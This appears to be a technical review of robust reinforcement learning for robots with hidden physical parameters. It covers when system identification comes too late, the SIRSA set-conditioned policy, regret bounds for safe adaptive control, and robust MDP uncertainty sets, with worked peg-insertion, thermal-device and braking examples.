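# Robust reinforcement learning over multiple uncertainty sets when system identification is too slow

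## Background on unknown dynamics, identification and robust learning

Robust reinforcement learning over multiple uncertainty sets trains a controller for a machine whose physical properties are not fully known. Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation, guided by a numerical reward. In use, the machine may have to carry a heavier load or cross a more slippery floor than expected. The controller can try to measure the unknown property as it runs, or it can act in a way that works tolerably whatever the property turns out to be. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches for cases where some properties become apparent too late to measure.

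The running example is a peg-insertion task in which a simulated robot arm has to put a peg into one of two boxes. The near box has a small hole that takes only small pegs, while the far box has a hole large enough for every peg. An episode lasts 50 time steps, which is enough time to try only one box. The arm earns a reward of 1 on each step that the peg is in a hole and 0 otherwise, so inserting the peg earlier earns more reward. The near box is therefore the better choice for small pegs, but large pegs require the far box.

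The arm starts without information about the size of its peg or the strength of its movements, meaning how far a given command will move it. According to the conference slides of Xie and colleagues, the arm can infer the strength of its movements within a few steps, but it can infer the peg's size only after trying to insert it. By then it no longer has time to reach the other box.

### The decision problem and its hidden context

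In the peg task the *state* consists of the arm's joint angles and velocities and the position and orientation of its gripping end. An *action* is a movement command. The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that picks an action for each state. The rewards of an episode add up to the *return*,

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less.

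A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of the possible states and actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The goal of standard reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return in a single MDP.

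A single MDP cannot describe the peg task, because the pegs differ and the same posture and command lead to a seated peg in one episode and a jammed peg in another. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced a model for such tasks in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. A contextual MDP has a set of possible *contexts* and a function that maps each context $c$ to an ordinary MDP. These MDPs share the same states and actions, but each has its own transition probabilities and rewards. The context stays fixed for the whole episode, and in the version they focus on, the agent cannot see it. Their motivating case was a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location and device, none of which is known when a new visitor arrives. In the peg task, the context is a pair of numbers, the peg's size and the strength of the arm's movements.

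Hallak and colleagues argued against adding the context to the state to form a single large MDP. The context never changes within an episode, so no transition leads from one context to another, and the enlarged MDP splits into separate chains. Keeping one model per context is more compact.

The peg task would be easy if the arm had access to the true context. Researchers often train a policy with this access, called an oracle, and compare it with policies that lack it.

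### Estimating the context

System identification means estimating the context from the observed history of states and actions, and then acting on the estimate. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, gave the idea a form that later work still follows. They trained two neural networks entirely in simulation:

- The universal policy takes the state and the physical parameters as inputs and outputs an action. During training the simulator supplies the true parameters, which vary from run to run.
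- The identification network takes a short window of recent states and actions and outputs an estimate of the parameters. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimate and the truth.

On an unfamiliar machine, the two networks run in a loop. The identification network estimates the machine's parameters from a window of recent history, the policy acts on that estimate, and the result enters the window for the next estimate. The first version did much worse than the same policy given the true parameters, because the identification network had trained only on motion from a policy that had them. One wrong estimate made the policy move in an unfamiliar way, which led to worse estimates. Yu and colleagues fixed this by adding training runs in which the policy acted on the network's own mistaken estimates. After three to five rounds of this training, performance came close to that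 of the policy given the true parameters.

Recent work follows the same pattern. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) treats a walking robot's joint limits, torque limits and mass properties as hidden context, which the robot estimates from its history and refines as it moves. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), a robot faces doors whose appearance doesn't reveal which of four mechanisms they use, and it forms a belief about each door from the outcomes of the actions it attempts. This belief carries over to a door with the same mechanism but a different shape, which is good evidence that it captures the mechanism and not just the details of one encounter.

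Identification works only if the context affects the data before the agent makes the decision that depends on it. The strength of the arm's movements meets this condition. The peg's size does not affect the data until the peg touches a box, so every history the arm can collect beforehand looks the same for a small peg as for a large one. Xie and colleagues call such a context non-identifiable. Under squared error, the best prediction from an uninformative history is the average over the training cases, so an identification network will output roughly the average peg size every time. If the average peg fits the near hole, a policy that trusts the estimate takes every peg to the near box, where the large ones jam and earn no reward. If the average peg is too big for the near hole, the policy always goes to the far box, which is safe but does not require identification. Training a more accurate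 network would not help, because its input contains no information about the peg's size.

Identification can also use data collected separately before the real task begins. Yu and colleagues noted that this may take many real-world trials, which are expensive and slow and can endanger the robot or people nearby. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adapts a two-legged robot of about 19 kg to extreme loads and oily ground with only around 30 minutes of data. But the robot still has to walk with the unfamiliar load to produce that data, and the peg task has no separate period for collecting it.

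### Preparing for the worst context

Robust learning leaves the context unestimated. It starts from an *uncertainty set*, written $\Xi$, which contains every context that is still plausible, and it looks for the policy whose return is best in the least favourable member of the set:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{c \in \Xi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[G_{\pi}^{c}\right].$$

Here $G_{\pi}^{c}$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$. The inner minimum gives a policy's return in its worst context, and the outer maximum picks the policy for which that return is highest.

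The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) observed that the best policy for an MDP can be very sensitive to its transition probabilities, and that estimates of those probabilities are often poor. They treated the problem as a game between the controller and an opponent called nature, which picks the most damaging transition probabilities from the uncertainty set. The shorter conference version, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, distinguishes games in which nature chooses once and must keep its choice from games in which it can choose again at every step.

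The game with fresh choices is far easier to solve. The usual method for an MDP works backwards from the end of the episode and picks the best action for each state. The robust method does the same, but replaces the expected future value of each action with its worst value over the uncertainty set. For suitably shaped sets, this adds almost no computation. The method requires that nature's choice in one state not limit its choices in others. The literature calls sets that meet this condition rectangular (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024, in the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

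Uncertainty about a hidden context is not rectangular, because the same context applies at every step. A peg that is too big for the near hole at step 10 is still too big at step 40, and the outcome of one insertion determines the size and with it everything else. Hallak and colleagues pointed this out in 2015. They suggested that when episodes are too short to reveal the context, it is reasonable to optimise the worst case over all contexts, but that the exact problem is intractable. Methods for robots therefore approximate it, typically by training in simulation on many sampled contexts and giving extra weight to those where the policy performs badly.

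What robust learning needs from its user is the set itself, and a single-set robust policy needs it before training. The choice is awkward. Xie and colleagues observed that a large set can produce a policy so conservative that it does poorly in every environment, while a small set may leave out the environment the machine actually meets. The baselines in *Beyond Domain Randomization* give an idea of the ranges involved. One covers payloads from −1 to 3 kg, which misses the 15 kg test load entirely. The other runs up to 20 kg and has to produce one way of walking for everything in between. (Both use domain randomisation, which trains on randomly drawn contexts and maximises the average return, so it is a milder relative of robust learning.)

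On the peg task, a robust policy whose uncertainty set includes large pegs always takes the far box, because the worst case for the near box is a jammed peg and a return of zero, and the far box does better than that for every size. This is the right choice for a large peg, but with a small one the arm wastes time on the longer trip. It does so even when the operator knows that every peg is small, because the policy has no input for that information. The standard robust policy also has no memory, so it has to hedge against both strong and weak movements throughout the episode, even though a few steps would be enough to show which kind it is dealing with.

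Researchers often criticize worst-case analysis for this pessimism. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) call it overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary, and they list Xie and colleagues among the less conservative alternatives. The criticism is fair as a description of physics, since nobody chooses the peg to make the arm fail, but whether it counts against the method depends on how serious a failure would be.

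### Why the worst case matters, and why there are no trial runs

In safety-critical applications, one bad outcome can outweigh many good ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that achieves high throughput by flying too close to obstacles. Its policy may have an excellent expected return but is still unacceptable, because a safety violation can be both rare and catastrophic.

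An average can hide a severe failure in one environment. Suppose a policy causes no damage in nine simulated environments and ten units of damage in the tenth. Its average damage is one unit, which may be within the budget, but if the real machine resembles the tenth environment, the policy exceeds the budget many times over. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) showed that domain randomisation has this weakness, because averaging over simulated dynamics, together with the simulators' own inaccuracy, can make the cost in training lower than the cost on the real system. To correct for this, the method adds a penalty wherever the randomised simulators' predictions of the next state differ.

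As and colleagues also want the policy to be safe "on first contact" with the real system, which researchers call zero-shot use. This is stricter than the requirement in some earlier work on safety. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, compared their agent to a person in an unfamiliar rental car, who drives slowly and takes wide turns until the car's responses become familiar. Their agent is similarly cautious, but it gets several episodes in the new environment and updates its model as it goes. This approach suits the rental car, where gentle driving is both safe and informative, but not the peg task, where nothing the arm can do before the attempt reveals the size. Xie and colleagues also judge each policy on its performance without practice episodes.

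Operators of industrial plants face a similar asymmetry. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) report in *DEPLOY-RL* that reinforcement learning often beats classical controllers in simulation but rarely reaches production in safety-critical processes, which they attribute to a lack of deployment criteria with statistical guarantees. The operator decides once whether to approve a finished controller. Approving an unsafe one can cause a safety violation, whereas withholding approval sacrifices only the difference in performance from a conventional controller. Where failures do little harm and retries are available, the argument for planning for the worst case is much weaker, and identification or plain averaging will usually perform better.

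### Giving the policy the uncertainty itself

The third answer, proposed by Xie and colleagues, is to give the policy the current uncertainty set as an input along with the state. This is called a *set-conditioned policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s, \Xi)$. They train it on many different sets, aiming for good worst-case performance on new ones too, a goal they named multi-set robustness. During an episode, an identification model shrinks the set wherever the history allows, and the policy stays cautious about the rest. Their algorithm, SIRSA, uses an average over the worst fraction of cases instead of the strict worst case. In the peg task, the first few movements narrow the range of movement strengths almost to a point, but the range of peg sizes doesn't change. If that range includes large pegs, the arm should go to the far box, now with well-judged movements. If the operator's initial set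 contains only small pegs, the same policy can go to the near box. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) later combined adaptation and robustness in a related way on a four-legged robot, with a single architecture that adapts to dynamics like those in training and falls back on robust behaviour when the dynamics are unfamiliar.

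## Deciding whether identification will come in time

Before training any policy, a designer can check whether each uncertain parameter affects the data before the controller makes the decision that depends on it, and how much return the controller loses by acting on a wrong value. The identification model can estimate a parameter that affects the data early enough, and the timing hardly matters if a wrong value loses little return. The controller therefore needs to be cautious only about parameters that affect the data too late and for which a wrong value would greatly reduce return.

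In the peg task, the strength of the arm's movements affects the data from the first step, while the peg's size affects it only late, and mistaking the size lowers the return a lot. Other parameters fall in between. Xie and colleagues also simulated a small four-legged robot, the Minitaur, in which commands to one leg fail with an unknown probability. One step reveals very little about this probability. Telling a failure rate of 0.4 from one of 0.6 with reasonable confidence takes about 100 steps, but an episode can last 500, so the estimate can still come in time. Knowing the probability also turned out to make little difference, so a wrong estimate cannot lower the return much. An oracle policy, which is given the true context, reached a worst-case return of 172, while the policies without access to it ranged from about 165 to 188.

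### Non-identifiable and critical contexts

Xie and colleagues gave both questions a formal version. Let $h_t$ be the history before step $t$, meaning all states, actions and rewards so far, and let $P^{c,\pi}(h_t)$ be the probability distribution of that history when policy $\pi$ acts in context $c$. The context $c$ is *non-identifiable* from the data that $\pi$ has collected by step $t$ if there is at least one other context $c' \neq c$ with

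$$P^{c,\pi}(h_t) = P^{c',\pi}(h_t).$$

(The 2022 text attaches "for all" to $c$ where it needs $c'$, and read literally it would let an empty set of alternatives qualify. The version here is what it evidently intends.)

Under this definition, whether a parameter is identifiable depends on both the time $t$ and the policy $\pi$. For example, a peg's size is non-identifiable at step 10 but identifiable after an attempted insertion. It stays non-identifiable as long as the policy keeps the peg away from the near box.

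Non-identifiability alone is harmless. Two pegs that differ by a hair produce the same history before contact, but if both fit the near hole, confusing them costs nothing. The second definition measures the cost. Let $\pi^*_c$ be the best policy for context $c$, and let $\mathcal{C}_t(c)$ be the set of contexts that produce the same distribution of histories up to step $t$ as $c$ does when $\pi^*_c$ acts. The worst-case gap is

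$$D(c) = \max_{c' \in \mathcal{C}_t(c)} \left( \mathbb{E}\left[G^{c}_{\pi^*_c}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[G^{c}_{\pi^*_{c'}}\right] \right).$$

$D(c)$ is the return the controller loses in context $c$ by following the policy for the most damaging context it could confuse with $c$. A *critical* context is one with a large $D(c)$. There is no fixed threshold, so the designer has to choose one.

The definition of $D(c)$ must use only the history before the decision, but the original has no time index. In the peg task, the best policy for a small peg inserts it into the near box, and the complete history of that episode would reveal the peg's size. The original definition would therefore count a small peg as identifiable, even though the information comes after the choice of box.

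In an invented example without discounting, the arm needs 15 of its 50 steps to reach the near hole and 30 to reach the far one. A small peg earns 35 in the near box and 20 in the far box, so $D(\text{small}) = 15$. A large peg earns 0 in the near box and 20 in the far box, so $D(\text{large}) = 20$. Going to the far box limits the loss to 15, compared with 20 for the near box, and also has the better worst-case return.

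These two criteria can disagree. If the near hole takes 5 steps and the far one 40, a small peg earns 45 or 10 and a large peg earns 0 or 10. The far hole has the better worst-case return, 10 against 0. But choosing it gives up 35 with a small peg, while choosing the near hole gives up only 10 with a large one, so minimising the largest gap favours the near hole. Xie and colleagues state the goal of minimising the worst-case gap when they introduce critical contexts, but SIRSA's policy optimises CVaR (conditional value at risk), the average over the worst cases. The gap is still a good tool for finding the parameters that matter.

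Both halves of the test are practical in simulation, where the true context is available. For the first half, a designer can train an identification network on histories that end at the decision and compare its error with that of always guessing the average value. If the network does no better, the history does not contain the needed information in time for the decision. Xie and colleagues suggest a related measure, the entropy of the belief about the context, which measures how spread out the belief is. A history that carries no information leaves the belief unchanged. For the second half, the designer can run the policy for one context in a simulator set to another and record the lost return.

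### The point-mass experiment

Xie and colleagues tested this reasoning on a task simple enough to isolate one parameter at a time. A point moves from left to right and has to get past a circular obstacle, a roundabout, centred on the straight line to its goal. The point's forward velocity is fixed within an episode, and the policy controls only its sideways movement. With the obstacle's radius $r$ and the point's position $(x_t, y_t)$, the reward at each step is

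$$r_t = 1 - \mathbb{1}\left[x_t^2 + y_t^2 < r^2\right] - 8\,|y_t|.$$

The point loses 1 unit of reward for every step it spends on the obstacle, and it also loses reward for straying from the straight line. The obstacle's size ranges from 0.025 to 0.075. Where the path around it is widest, the penalty for straying is 0.6 per step for the largest obstacle and 0.2 for the smallest, so a wide detour loses much more reward than necessary when the obstacle is small.

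In one version, only the velocity was unknown, between 0.06 and 0.1. A single step reveals it, since the state includes the point's position. In the other version, only the obstacle's size was unknown, and the policy can learn about it only when the point touches the obstacle. The experiment compared two set-conditioned policies over 20 new uncertainty sets. One used an identification model and maximised the average return. The other, Multi-Set EPOpt, had no identification model and trained on the worst fraction of contexts in each set.

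The identification policy had the better worst-case performance when the velocity was unknown, because it adapted to the value it measured while the robust policy hedged against velocities that the first step had already ruled out. The robust policy did better when the obstacle's size was unknown. Plots of the paths with both parameters unknown are consistent with this: the identification policy tended to pass too close and hit the obstacle, while the robust policy followed the edge of the largest obstacle in its set even when the real one was much smaller.

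The identification error was 0.071 for the obstacle's size and 0.035 for the velocity. These cannot be errors in the parameters' own units. The obstacle's range is only 0.05 wide, so a guess at its midpoint would never be off by more than 0.025. A midpoint guess for the velocity would never be off by more than 0.02. The two numbers are usable only relative to each other, and they suggest that the model's error was about twice as large for the obstacle's size as for the velocity.

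The experiment supports the test, but the two policies differed in their objective as well as in whether they identified anything, so part of the robust policy's advantage on the obstacle may come from training on bad cases. Contact also does little harm in this task. In one plotted run, SIRSA touched the obstacle, used the information to correct its path, and carried on. In many real systems, the operator cannot allow the action that would reveal the parameter.

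### Commitment and the evidence available before it

Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, studies adaptive control when safety limits the available evidence. The controller's probability of violating safety must be at most $\eta$ in every context that is plausible at the start, but it may otherwise learn and adapt freely. Its *regret* in a context is the difference between its expected reward and that of a safe oracle. Much previous work on adaptive control assumes that ordinary safe operation keeps producing informative data, so the only open question is how fast the controller learns. Saligrama asks whether safe operation produces enough data at all.

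The argument compares a target context $c$, in which a bold action would work well, with an alternative $c'$, in which the same action would be unsafe. *Commitment* is the first action after which the controller can no longer continue safely if $c'$ is true. With a peg of unknown size, the arm commits when it has moved so far towards the near box that it no longer has time to reach the other one.

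The controller can justify the committing action only with evidence recorded before it chooses that action, because the observation that the action produces comes too late. Saligrama measures this evidence in nats, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two contexts. One nat moves the log of the odds by 1 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. *Pre-commitment information*, $I$, is the largest divergence that any safe policy can collect before it commits. The divergence adds up step by step, so a designer can often bound $I$ by bounding what each step contributes.

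Non-identifiability here is a matter of degree. The divergence is zero if the two contexts produce identical histories up to the commitment, and small but positive if the histories differ slightly. In the second case, the useful question is how much evidence is enough.

The lower bound on regret then takes three steps.

1. Suppose commitment leads to a violation under $c'$. The safety requirement then limits the probability of commitment in $c'$ to some small $\alpha \le \eta$.
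2. With little evidence, a policy cannot behave very differently in the two contexts, because it cannot tell which one it is in. A policy that almost never commits in $c'$ therefore cannot commit often in $c$ either. In $c$, the probability of never committing is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-I} - \alpha$.
3. Let $\Delta$ be the part of the oracle's reward in $c$ that is out of reach without committing. The policy loses at least that share of $\Delta$:

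$$R \;\ge\; \Delta\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-I} - \alpha\right) - \zeta.$$

The small correction $\zeta$ allows for the rare runs that violate safety and may earn extra reward by doing so.

The peg task is the extreme case, with $I = 0$ if the operator treats a jammed peg as a violation and every plausible history before the choice of box is the same for both peg sizes. By the exact version of the theorem, a safe policy then chooses the near box with the same probability for small pegs as for large ones, and that probability is at most $\alpha$. The policy therefore gives up nearly all of the near box's advantage.

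### A worked example with limited thermal headroom

Saligrama illustrates the bound with a device that heats up in use. In each of $T$ rounds the controller chooses a command $u_t$ between 0 and $U$ and earns a reward of $u_t$. The command also uses up thermal headroom $d_t$, which must not fall below zero:

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \theta u_t^2.$$

The hidden context is the wear $\theta$. A healthy device has $\theta = 0$ and never heats up, and a worn one has $\theta = 1$. After each command the controller gets a noisy reading $y_t = \theta u_t + \xi_t$, where the noise $\xi_t$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. Larger commands earn more reward and reveal more about $\theta$, but on a worn device they also use more headroom.

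In this example, $T = 1000$, $U = 1$, the initial headroom is 2, $\sigma = 1$, and the permitted violation probability is $1/T^2$, or one in a million.

On a healthy device, the oracle uses full power in every round and earns 1000. A controller that has to stay safe for a worn device must keep the sum of its squared commands at or below 2. Under that limit, it can earn at most $\sqrt{1000 \times 2} \approx 45$, by using a command of about 0.045 in every round. The gap is therefore about 955.

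A command $u_t$ yields $u_t^2/2$ nats of evidence about whether the device is worn. The squared commands can sum to at most 2 before commitment, so the total evidence is at most 1 nat, whether the controller issues two large commands or a thousand small ones.

One nat is far too little. With a permitted risk of one in a million, the bound on regret stays positive until the evidence reaches $\ln(10^6/2) \approx 13.1$ nats. With 1 nat, the formula gives

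$$R \ge 955 \times \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-1} \approx 176,$$

after corrections too small to affect the rounded figure. Every controller that meets the safety requirement, whatever its learning method, loses at least 176 on a healthy device. That figure comes from a convenient simplification, and the true situation is worse. Solving the theorem's exact inequality for the same numbers shows that a safe controller commits on a healthy device less than 10% of the time, which puts the loss at about 864 or more.

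Running the device for longer doesn't help. The oracle's advantage grows in proportion to $T$, but the evidence needed also grows, roughly as $2 \ln T$ if the permitted risk stays at $1/T^2$, and the evidence available remains 1 nat.

This result depends heavily on how much risk is permitted, though. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of overheating a worn device, the same formula guarantees a loss of only about 78. Saligrama notes that the theorem does not cover a rule that limits the total amount of violation over a run without limiting its probability in each context, and near-optimal learning can be possible under such a rule. The theorem does apply to a limit on the CVaR of a loss. If commitment in the wrong context causes a loss of at least $m$, and the CVaR of the loss may not exceed $\kappa$, then the probability of such a commitment is at most $\kappa/m$, which can replace $\alpha$.

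The mechanism extends beyond this toy example. Saligrama proves the same kind of result for a linear system with a quadratic cost, where the controller fully observes the state it regulates but doesn't know which of two inputs uses up a hidden safety margin. Every safe policy's regret again grows in proportion to the length of the run.

### Slow identification and identification that safety rules out

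Sometimes an estimate is late because the estimator is slow. For example, every step of ordinary walking adds some evidence about the Minitaur's failure rate, so a better estimator or a longer run would sharpen the estimate without the robot having to do anything dangerous.

The thermal device is different because its controller has already collected all the evidence it safely can, and no estimator can get more than 1 nat out of that record. For the peg's size, the limit is time. If the episode were long enough to try both boxes, trying the near one would no longer be a commitment, because a failed attempt would still leave time for the far one. The attempt would then be a safe way to measure the peg. A designer can tell these cases apart by asking how much more evidence the controller would have before committing if it had twice as long.

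| Hidden parameter | Evidence in time, given a longer run | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of a leg | Grows with every step | More steps or a better estimator |
| Peg size | None, until the episode is long enough for both boxes | A longer episode, or a measurement before the start |
| Wear of the thermal device | At most 1 nat | More headroom, a better sensor, or a looser safety requirement |

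Fixing the thermal device means changing the equipment, and some changes are cheap. With the other numbers unchanged, the available evidence reaches 13.1 nats if the initial headroom rises from 2 to about 26 or the sensor's noise falls from 1 to about 0.28.

If the device slowly recovers headroom, regaining an amount $b$ in each round, the evidence available over $T$ rounds becomes $1 + bT/2$ nats, which grows without limit for any positive $b$. With $b = 0.1$, that comes to 51 nats over 1000 rounds. Saligrama considers a policy that stays within the worn device's limits until the likelihood ratio reaches a million to one, or 13.8 nats, and then switches to full power. At this rate of recovery, the policy would wait for roughly a quarter of the run, which is a substantial delay, but it would eventually have enough evidence to switch.

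A different sensor can have the same effect. The original sensor responds to wear only while a command is active. If the new one instead measures the remaining headroom, the controller can run the same safe test on the same machine, using half of the initial 2 units. A healthy device still has 2 units afterwards, while a worn one has 1. That difference persists after the command ends, so the controller can set its commands to zero and keep taking readings. Each reading adds half a nat, so about 28 readings supply the 13.8 nats.

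Limited evidence can also narrow the set of contexts without identifying a single one. Saligrama gives an example with eight components, one of which is drifting towards a safety limit. The controller isn't told which, and it can inspect one component per round, with noisy results, for 36 rounds before it must act. It then divides its protection among the remaining components, and its output falls as the list gets longer. Over a run of 1000 rounds, a controller that kept all eight earned 0.157 per round, one that removed components when the evidence was strong enough earned 0.389, and an oracle earned 1. The narrowed list held 3.6 components on average, and it was down to one in only about 11% of the 100,000 simulated runs. Most of the improvement came from partial narrowing. This is encouraging for set-conditioned policies, which can use every reduction in the set.

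### When a safe experiment can help

So far, the controller has gathered evidence only as a by-product of doing the task, but it can also act in order to learn. Xie and colleagues left this question open. Their tasks contained parameters that a single step reveals and parameters that nothing reveals in time. They noted that when only a coordinated sequence of actions would reveal a parameter, the controller must balance exploration and robustness.

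Saligrama gives a sufficient condition for such experiments to work. The experiment must be safe in every context that is still plausible, and afterwards the system must return to a state from which the experiment can safely be repeated. Each repetition must add information, and the loss from a slightly wrong estimate must shrink as the estimate improves. The parameter must stay fixed while the evidence accumulates. The proof covers a single unknown number for which the designer knows which direction is cautious.

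The example is a vehicle that approaches a wall from a distance $L$ with unknown braking efficiency $\theta$. In each episode the controller chooses the initial speed $v$, which is also its reward, and then brakes as hard as it can. The vehicle needs a distance of $v^2/(2\theta)$ to stop, so the highest safe speed is $\sqrt{2L\theta}$. Each safe stop also gives a noisy measurement of $\theta$. Unlike the thermal device, the vehicle loses nothing by repeating the manoeuvre.

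The controller computes an interval that contains the true $\theta$ with high probability and chooses its speed as if $\theta$ were at the lower end. The interval narrows with each stop, so the speed rises. Saligrama proves that the total regret over $T$ episodes grows no faster than $\sqrt{T \log T}$, so the average loss per episode goes to zero. In the simulated version, $L = 1$, the efficiency lies between 0.5 and 1.5 with a true value of 1, and the measurement noise is 0.3. A cautious controller always enters at speed 1, while the oracle enters at about 1.41, so the cautious controller's total regret over 5000 episodes is about 2070. By the same formulas, the learning controller's speed is typically about 1.27 after 100 stops. None of 20,000 simulated runs hit the wall.

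The example also shows why using an estimate directly is dangerous. Suppose the controller averages its measurements and drives at the speed that would be safe if the average were exactly right. Half of the time the average is too high, and the vehicle hits the wall. More measurements make the overshoot smaller, but the probability of a collision in each episode stays at one half. The chance of at least one collision passes 80% by the eleventh episode. A controller near a safety limit needs a measure of how wrong its estimate might be, as well as the estimate itself.

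The condition is hard to meet here. The vehicle gets thousands of episodes with a reset after each one, but a policy facing an unfamiliar machine may have only one short episode. The policy then has to finish the experiment before the commitment, with enough time left in the episode to use the result.

### Planning informative actions that remain safe

Two methods from late 2026 choose informative actions automatically while keeping the system within its limits. They rest on different assumptions about the uncertainty.

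The first method, A-SLS, comes from *Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, 2026). It repeatedly plans a path a short way ahead, together with a tube around the path that contains every position the robot might reach given its uncertainty. The path is acceptable only if the whole tube avoids the obstacles. Most earlier methods of this type use the current uncertainty for the entire plan, which makes the tube wider than necessary because the robot will learn along the way.

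A-SLS predicts how much the planner will learn about the robot's unknown parameters along each candidate path. The robot model determines how strongly each parameter will affect the motion at each step, and the assumed disturbance limits determine how much noise could hide that effect. From these, the planner can compute in advance how wide the range of plausible parameter values could still be after each future measurement, although it cannot know where the range will be centred. It can therefore count on the learning that will happen even under the least favourable disturbances, and prefer paths that guarantee more of it.

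Srinivasan and colleagues tested deliberate information gathering on a simulated quadrotor with three unknown wind parameters. When the planner was rewarded for informative paths, the quadrotor climbed to where the air was calmer, measured the wind more precisely and then descended to its goal. With the reward, the volume of the remaining parameter range was about a fiftieth of what it was without it, and the average final distance from the goal was 1.2 cm instead of 3.4 cm. The quadrotor stayed inside its predicted tube in all 200 runs, including 80 with disturbances chosen to be difficult.

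The method also ran fast enough for a simulated four-legged robot with 61 state variables and unknown damping in eight joints. The method completed 38 of 40 runs, while a robust controller of the same type without learning remained stable in 24. The errors in the robot's model exceeded the assumed disturbance limits, so these runs are evidence of good behaviour outside the guarantee but do not test the guarantee. On a real Crazyflie, a 35-gram drone, the controller started with an overestimate of the thrust. The drone sank at first, then recovered its height after about half a second as the estimate improved. This delay was acceptable because the drone had room to sink, but it would not have been if the drone had started just above the ground.

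The guarantee holds only if the model is correct apart from its unknown parameters, the initial range contains their true values, and disturbances stay within known limits.

Liu and Khosravi (2026), in *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design*, replace the hard limits with probabilities. Their method, SPOID, is for a stable linear system whose response to an input is unknown. It starts from a Gaussian distribution over the possible responses, assumes Gaussian measurement noise, and updates the distribution after each measurement. At every step it uses the distribution to build an ellipsoid of plausible responses, then picks inputs that balance tracking a target against gathering information while keeping the output within its limits for every response in the ellipsoid.

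The method adopts a new ellipsoid only if it lies inside the old one and still has a high enough probability of containing the true response. The set of plausible responses therefore never grows, and a plan that was safe earlier remains available. Liu and Khosravi prove that the system stays within its limits for the whole run with a probability the designer chooses, and that adding a small random signal to the input eventually shrinks the uncertainty to zero. The method needs no earlier data from the system, but its safety guarantee depends on how sound the starting distribution is.

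The results so far come from simulation. In one test, the target swung between −240 and 240, while the safe limits for the output were −200 and 200. The system tracked the target poorly at first while it explored, then followed it closely, and in the run shown it did not follow the target past the limits. The ellipsoid shrank markedly only once the number of measurements exceeded the number of unknown coefficients, which gives a rough minimum for how long identification takes in such a system. A version that planned for the worst-case tracking error used gentler inputs and therefore learned more slowly than one that planned for the average error, so caution about performance can delay identification.

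SPOID avoids the thermal device's problem because it controls a stable system, in which the effect of an input dies away. The controller can apply small test inputs indefinitely because its safety margin recovers.

Neither method can obtain information that safe actions don't produce. If a parameter doesn't affect the motion along any safe path, the A-SLS forecast shows its range staying the same width for the entire plan, and the tube has to allow for every value in that range. The forecast can therefore be used to test whether identification will come in time, if the model is good enough to trust.

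## Defining the uncertain parameters and the uncertainty sets

Once a designer knows which parameters the controller cannot identify in time, they must represent the remaining uncertainty as a set. A transition-level set contains plausible probabilities for each next state. A parametric set contains plausible values of a few physical quantities, such as mass or peg size, and a simulator or formula turns each combination of values into a complete model of the machine. The theory of robust MDPs began with transition-level sets, but SIRSA uses parametric sets because of weaknesses in the transition-level approach.

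### Sets of transition probabilities

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, which became a journal article in 2005, worked out the theory at about the same time as Nilim and El Ghaoui. In a robust MDP, nature picks the transition function from an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. In formal terms, a rectangular set is a product of separate sets, one for each pair of state and action:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{(s,a)} \mathcal{P}(s,a).$$

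A looser version, called s-rectangular, allows links between the actions available in one state but not between states.

Because nature chooses separately for each pair, one enormous minimisation over whole transition functions becomes many small ones. If $V(s)$ is the best return that the controller can guarantee from state $s$, then

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} p(s')\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

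An algorithm can start from any guess for $V$, apply the right-hand side in every state, and repeat until the values converge. In Iyengar's tests with 500 states and 10 actions, the robust and ordinary versions both needed about 150 iterations, and the robust one took a little under twice as long. With 2000 states it took nearly five times as long, which is still manageable.

The drawback is that nature can combine parameter values that could not occur together in a real system. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The probability of red is 1/3 whatever the mix. Suppose there are between 15 and 45 blue balls. A rectangular set lets nature use one number of blue balls for the announcement and another for the final colour. With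 15 blue balls, the ball is not green with probability 45/90. With 45 blue balls, a ball that is not green is red with probability 30/75. The worst-case probability of red is then 45/90 × 30/75 = 0.2, so planning for it undervalues a bet on red by 40%.

In the peg task, a rectangular set would allow the arm's movements to be weak on the way to a box and strong at the hole, so that the arm arrives late and then overshoots, which no single arm does. Rectangular sets make more sense when conditions change between visits to a state. Iyengar contrasts a road network, where delays may have changed by the time a vehicle returns to a junction, with a fast data network, where they probably haven't.

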